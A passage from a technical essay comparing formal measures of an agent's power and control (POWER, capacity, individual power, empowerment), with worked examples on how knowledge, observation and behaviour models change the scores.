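Mistry and Liljeholm interpret this as a sign that control has value in itself. In rounds where the room without control had a higher expected payout, $2.30 against $1.95, students chose between the rooms at about chance. In rounds where it had a lower expected payout, $1.60, they clearly preferred the room with control. Mistry and Liljeholm take this to suggest that students gave up money for control. But the $1.95 is an average over both machines in the room with control. A student who always played the better one would also have expected $2.30 per play, so choosing that room need not have cost anything.

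The token values also changed from time to time, always after the student had committed to a room, so it was useful to be able to switch machines. Mistry and Liljeholm accept that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if the values had stayed fixed. POWER and individual power also give the room with control a higher score, so the result doesn't favour capacity over them.

The raw count of possible outcomes also fits the first experiment, because students could get three colours in the room with control and only two in the other. A second experiment, with 24 students, addressed this by making one room in each round "self-play", where the student chose the machines, and the other "auto-play", where a computer alternated between them. Auto-play still produced all three colours in a high-divergence room, but the student could not influence which one came up. Students chose the high-divergence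 room more often when it was self-play (*t*(23) = 2.41, *p* = 0.025). When it was auto-play and the zero-divergence room was self-play, they chose between the two at chance. They also preferred self-play to auto-play more strongly when both rooms had high divergence than when both had none (*p* = 0.039). These effects were about half the size of the effect in the first experiment, and the sample was small, but they count against the idea that people just want more possible outcomes.

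Giovanni and Liljeholm (2026), in *Substance use and the value of control*, used a similar task with 133 people who had a history of using stimulants, opioids, sedatives or alcohol. Each participant chose a room 48 times and played four times after each choice, for up to $15 in real money. They saw the value of each colour only after choosing a room. The researchers set the payouts so that rooms with more divergence or free choice never had a higher expected payout than the alternatives.

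People who had not used drugs for at least three months preferred rooms that combined free choice with divergent machines, as healthy volunteers had in earlier studies by the same group. People who had used drugs within the past month did not show this preference. The difference was clearest for stimulants. Among recovering stimulant users, a model in which people value free choice in proportion to divergence fitted better than models in which they value free choice alone or learn only from money. Among current users, the three models fitted about equally well. Recent use might weaken the preference, or people who value control might find it easier to stop. The study compared different people at one time, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

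Feeling in control may also differ from what these measures capture. *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow* describes an experiment in which players of a tile-hitting game rated how much control they felt over their outcomes. Its analysis separated these ratings from a mutual-information measure similar to one that earlier work had equated with controllability.

Mistry and Liljeholm's rooms can't show whether people mind spread, because every machine had the same amount. A direct test would let people choose between two rooms with two machines each. In the first room, each machine always gives its own colour. In the second, each machine gives one of two colours at random, and the machines share no colours. Both rooms have a capacity of 1 bit, so people should be indifferent between them if capacity describes what they value. If individual power at exponent 2 describes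 what they value, with the colours as goals, they should prefer the first room.

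## Whether power depends on what the agent knows and observes

The students who chose between Mistry and Liljeholm's rooms had learned beforehand what each slot machine paid. Someone without that knowledge would have had the same machines but no way to use the difference between them. A measure based on the best possible policy gives the students and this person the same score, because the best policy is the same whether or not anyone has found it.

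### Two lotteries

A lottery shows how ignorance of a settled fact differs from chance. Suppose one of a million tickets wins. A buyer's chance of winning is one in a million whether the organisers draw the number after sales close or draw it before sales open and lock it in a safe. But the buyer scores much higher on the measures when the number is drawn before sales open, because one of the buyer's possible policies is then certain to win.

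| Measure | Late draw | Early draw |
|---|---|---|
| Best attainment probability of winning | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Capacity, for winning or losing (bits) | 0 | 1 |
| Individual power, exponent 2, goals "win" and "lose" | about 0 | 1 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.50 | 0.67 |

On every line, the buyer in the early draw scores the same as someone who may simply choose whether to win.

The two scores come from taking an average and a maximum in different orders. If *w* is the winning number and *a* the ticket, then for the early draw

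$$\mathbb{E}_w\left[\max_a P(\text{win} \mid a, w)\right] = 1, \qquad \max_a \mathbb{E}_w\left[P(\text{win} \mid a, w)\right] = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

On the left, the choice of ticket may depend on the number in the safe, but on the right it can't. Showing the buyer the number would raise the second figure to the first, so the gap is the value of that information. The late draw has no gap because there is nothing to find out before sales close. Kenny's face-down pack is like an early draw, since the order of the cards is already fixed but he can't pick out a red one on request.

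### POWER for the policies an agent can find

Turner and colleagues deal with the unknown winning ticket in an appendix. They replace the optimal policy with a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the policy the agent would actually use. Informally, this is the best policy the agent knows about. POWER then becomes

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}\left[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right]$$

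where *s*′ is the state that follows the agent's first action, and the average is over reward functions and over chance. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

The example has a start state and 10^(10^10) actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the start, half of the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half of the actions lead to end state 1 and half to end state 2. On the right, one action leads to end state 3, another leads to end state 4, and all the rest lead to end state 5.

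An agent that knows nothing about this world tries actions at random. It soon learns how to reach end states 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly not find the two actions that lead to 3 and 4 in any reasonable period. Turner and colleagues describe three stages of knowledge. At first the agent acts at random whatever its goal, so its score is the average reward. Next it can choose the best of three end states, and finally the best of all five. With uniform rewards, a choice among *n* end states again scores *n*/(*n* + 1), so the scores for the three stages are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6.

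| What the agent knows | At the start | In the left-hand state | In the right-hand state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All but the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The world is the same in all three rows, but the better position depends on what the agent knows. An agent at the second stage gains power by going left, where it has a real choice, while an agent that knows everything gains more by going right. If the agent discovers just one of the rare actions, the two sides tie at 2/3.

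The same method works on the four sure buttons if they are unlabeled and the agent may press only once. If the agent knows the four possible outcomes but not which button gives which, it scores 0.5, the same as with the random draw. Knowing what one button does raises the score to 0.64, and knowing two raises it to 0.73. If it knows three, it can work out the fourth and scores the full 0.8.

False beliefs lower an agent's score more than ignorance does. If someone relabels the buttons so that every label is wrong, an agent that trusts the labels never gets the outcome it likes best. It gets one of the other three, which average 0.4, so it scores lower than an agent with no choice at all. That makes sense for a forecast of how well the agent will do, but it is odd for a measure of power, since the agent could do better by ignoring the labels.

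Turner and colleagues don't specify how to find pol for a real agent. Whoever uses the measure has to supply it.

### Whether an unknown option is still an option

One objection is that agents learn, so a measure that leaves out options the agent has not yet discovered will soon be out of date. Turner and colleagues partly support this view. They accept that learned policies are rarely optimal, but note that their field is working to improve them "toward optimality", and they describe an agent as gaining power when it improves its policy.

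A lock with a four-digit code shows when the objection is right. A thief who doesn't know the code has one chance in 10,000 on the first try. But if he tries every code, at five seconds each, he is certain to open the lock within 14 hours, and after that he knows the code and can open it whenever he likes. A faulty lock that ignores the digits and opens at random, on average once in 10,000 tries, gives him the same chance on the first try. After 10,000 tries, though, he still has a 37% chance of not having opened it, and opening it once doesn't help him open it again, because there is no code to learn.

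The lock that can be learned is better for the thief than the random one only if he can keep trying. If an alarm goes off after three wrong codes, his chance is 3 in 10,000 with either lock. Similarly, the buyer in the early-draw lottery finds out which ticket won only when it is too late to buy it, and next week's draw has a new number.

An agent can also learn without trial and error. In Turner and colleagues' example, writing down one action takes ten billion digits, or about four gigabytes. The agent would never find the two rare actions by searching, but it could receive both in a file. The thief could likewise get the code from a careless employee.

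Which of the two scores to use depends on the question. POWER for the policies the agent can find is the right score for someone who needs the lock open this afternoon. The safe's owner should care about what a thief could come to do, and should count the code as an option the thief has not yet discovered. The owner also has reason to ask how long the discovery would take, because even a 40-digit code that the thief could not realistically find would count as an option.

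One calculation can cover both questions if the state includes what the agent has seen so far. The agent may use any policy that depends only on its observations, and the person measuring its power sets a time limit. With *n* tries at the four-digit lock, the agent's highest probability of opening it is *n*/10,000, which is nearly zero for one try and 1 if the agent has a night to try every combination.

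### Scoring people by a model of their behaviour

Heitzig and Potham calculate individual power from what a person would probably do, not from the best policy. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham gave a specific model. With probability ν the person acts out of habit, following a default policy π⁰. Otherwise the person tends towards actions that seem good for the goal *g*:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \nu\, \pi^0(a \mid s, g) + (1-\nu)\, \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,g,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,g,b)}}$$

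*Q* is how promising the person thinks an action is, and β is how reliably the person picks the most promising one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the action that seems most promising. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham instead accept any model of how people act on their goals as an input.

Adding options can lower an agent's measured power if the model assumes that the agent sometimes chooses wrongly. Suppose each of *k* buttons always achieves a different goal. A person without habits presses the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + *k* − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Heitzig and Potham show that individual power is highest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) buttons, where ζ is the reliability exponent, and falls as more are added. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the peak is at about 19 buttons.

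| Buttons | Chance of pressing the right one | Individual power, exponent 2 | Individual power, exponent 1 | Either exponent, perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 2.40 | 3.32 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.51 | 4.08 | 6.64 |

Heitzig and Potham present this as a reason for a robot not to overwhelm people. But the result depends as much on the exponent as on the person's mistakes, because at exponent 1 the score keeps rising however many buttons there are. The model also assumes that each extra button adds another mistake, as likely as any other. This may be true of a hundred unsorted buttons, but people can find a word among the many thousands in a dictionary because the words are in alphabetical order.

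Another of their examples resembles the early-draw lottery. A robot can do task A or task B, and a person can press one of two buttons. If the robot publicly commits to what each button does, a person who always chooses well can get either task for certain and scores 1 bit. If the robot has a fixed plan but keeps it secret, the model treats the person's press as a coin toss. At exponent 2 the score is then −1 bit, lower than the 0 bits for a robot that does task A without asking. A measure that assumed the best policy would give 1 bit with or without the announcement, so it would give the robot no reason to label the buttons.

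Under the behaviour model, help in correcting mistakes also increases a person's measured power. If a person presses the wrong one of two buttons 10% of the time and a robot acts immediately, the person gets the intended task with probability 0.9. If the robot asks for confirmation twice and starts again whenever the answers conflict, the figure rises to 0.988, even with a discount of 1% per step for the delay. The questions don't help someone who never makes mistakes.

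All of this depends on the robot's model of the person being right. Suppose a robot believes that β is 5 when it is really 3. It will offer 147 buttons and calculate that the person has 5.2 bits of power. The person will actually press the right button 12% of the time and have 1.1 bits, less than they would have with four buttons. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models of people, and hence "wishful thinking". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who also use such models, note that their guarantees hold for the actual person only as far as the model is accurate.

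Underestimating someone can be just as harmful. If a person never uses the side door in the model, a robot can lock it without lowering the person's score. A score based on the person's best policy would drop if the door leads anywhere the other doors don't. This is a good reason to calculate both scores when one agent can take options away from another.

### Watching a switch

So far the agent has not known how its world works. An agent that knows every probability can still be at a disadvantage if it can't see what is happening while it acts.

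Suppose a switch is off, and each press flips it with probability 0.8. The agent wants it on and can press up to three times. If it must choose the number of presses in advance, its best plan is to press once, which leaves the switch on with probability 0.8. Two presses leave it on with probability 0.32, because the second usually undoes the first, and three leave it on with probability 0.608. An agent that can see the switch presses until it is on and then stops. It fails only if all three presses fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992.

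Control engineers call the first way of acting open-loop and the second closed-loop. The open-loop agent's best plan succeeds 80% of the time, even if it has a hundred presses. The closed-loop agent can get as close to certainty as it likes if it has enough presses. An agent that gets one look, after the first press, falls in between and succeeds 96% of the time.

| Measure, for the final position of the switch | Fixed plan | Watching and stopping |
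|---|---|---|
| Best attainment probability of "on" | 0.80 | 0.992 |
| Positions reachable with probability 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Capacity (bits) | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Individual power, exponent 2 (bits) | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.633 | 0.665 |

An agent that could set the switch directly would score 1 bit on capacity and individual power and 0.667 on POWER. The watching agent scores almost as high, although its presses are no more reliable than the other agent's.

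Observation can also change which action an agent should take first. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), going down at the first step always leads to 20 points, while going up leads to one of two states at random. In one state, going up again gives 30 points and going down gives nothing. In the other, these rewards are reversed. An open-loop agent would average 15 points by going up first, whatever it planned to do next, so it goes down and gets 20. A closed-loop agent goes up, sees which state it is in, and always gets 30.

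*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) has a similar case in which the random event has already happened. An obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage of a short route, and the agent can see which one only after entering. An open-loop planner evaluates "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and each might fail. The obstacle's position is like the number in the safe, except that the agent can see it before choosing.

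### Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment

POWER and the best attainment probability are closed-loop measures when the agent sees the state, because a policy specifies what to do in each situation. Empowerment began as an open-loop measure, which treats a whole sequence of actions, chosen in advance, as a single message. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that this greatly simplifies the calculation, since each sequence counts as one action. In the switch example, an agent that can press or not press at each of three steps has eight possible sequences, but 128 possible rules for whether to press given what it has observed so far. Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that most existing work had used the open-loop version.

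The simplification can mislead when chance is involved. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) describes a grid world in which some mishaps send the agent back to the start. In the middle of the grid, an agent that carries out a sequence of moves without reacting to what it observes becomes more likely to be reset as the sequence gets longer. Open-loop empowerment therefore falls quickly there with the length of the sequence. It is highest in a corridor in the corner, so an agent that seeks it goes to the corridor and stays there. Closed-loop empowerment is highest in the middle, where the agent can reach the most squares. The paper concludes that open-loop policies are unsuitable even for measuring empowerment.

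Open-loop measures, which assume the agent fixes its actions beforehand, make agents look less reliable the further ahead they plan, even when the agents could easily correct each slip as it happened. Suppose an agent wants to stop exactly 90 squares along a path, and each step fails to move it one time in ten. If it has to fix the number of steps beforehand, its best chance of success is 13%. If it can count the squares as it goes and has 120 steps available, it almost always succeeds.

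One of the two main ways to close the loop, used by Ji and colleagues, is to let the agent choose a skill instead of a fixed sequence of actions. With the switch, the useful skills are "press until it is on" and "leave it alone". If the outcome is the position after three steps, choosing between them gives the 0.97 bits in the table.

The other way uses directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy (2010) with proposing it for closed-loop empowerment and showing in an example that feedback raises the score. For actions *A* and states *S* over *T* steps, it is

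$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

Each term of the directed information measures how much information the agent's actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already give. Ordinary mutual information doesn't isolate the agent's influence, because actions also carry information about events the agent only reacts to. Suppose a lamp turns red or green with equal probability, and a person then presses a dummy button of the same colour. The presses and the lamp share 1 bit of mutual information, although the person has no influence on the lamp. The directed information from the presses to the lamp is zero, because the lamp lights up before the person presses.

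Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define closed-loop empowerment as the highest directed information from the agent's actions to the whole sequence of states. It can never be lower than the open-loop score, because it also allows fixed sequences of actions. For the switch, each press either flips it or doesn't, and conveys at most 0.62 bits whether or not the agent has seen the earlier results. Three steps therefore give 1.85 bits in either case, if the outcome is the full record of flips. Watching does help the agent leave the switch in the position it wants, but only the versions based on the final state measure this benefit.

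An open-loop score is right for an agent that can't observe anything between its actions, such as someone who posts three letters on the same day and can't wait for the first reply. In other cases, the score should take account of what the agent will observe and when. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume throughout that everyone sees the full state, and say that relaxing this assumption would change their calculation of what a person can attain. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper sketches a version for people who see only part of the state, in which a person's chances depend on a memory of past observations. Under that version, the buyer in the early-draw lottery would have one chance in a million until somebody opened the safe.
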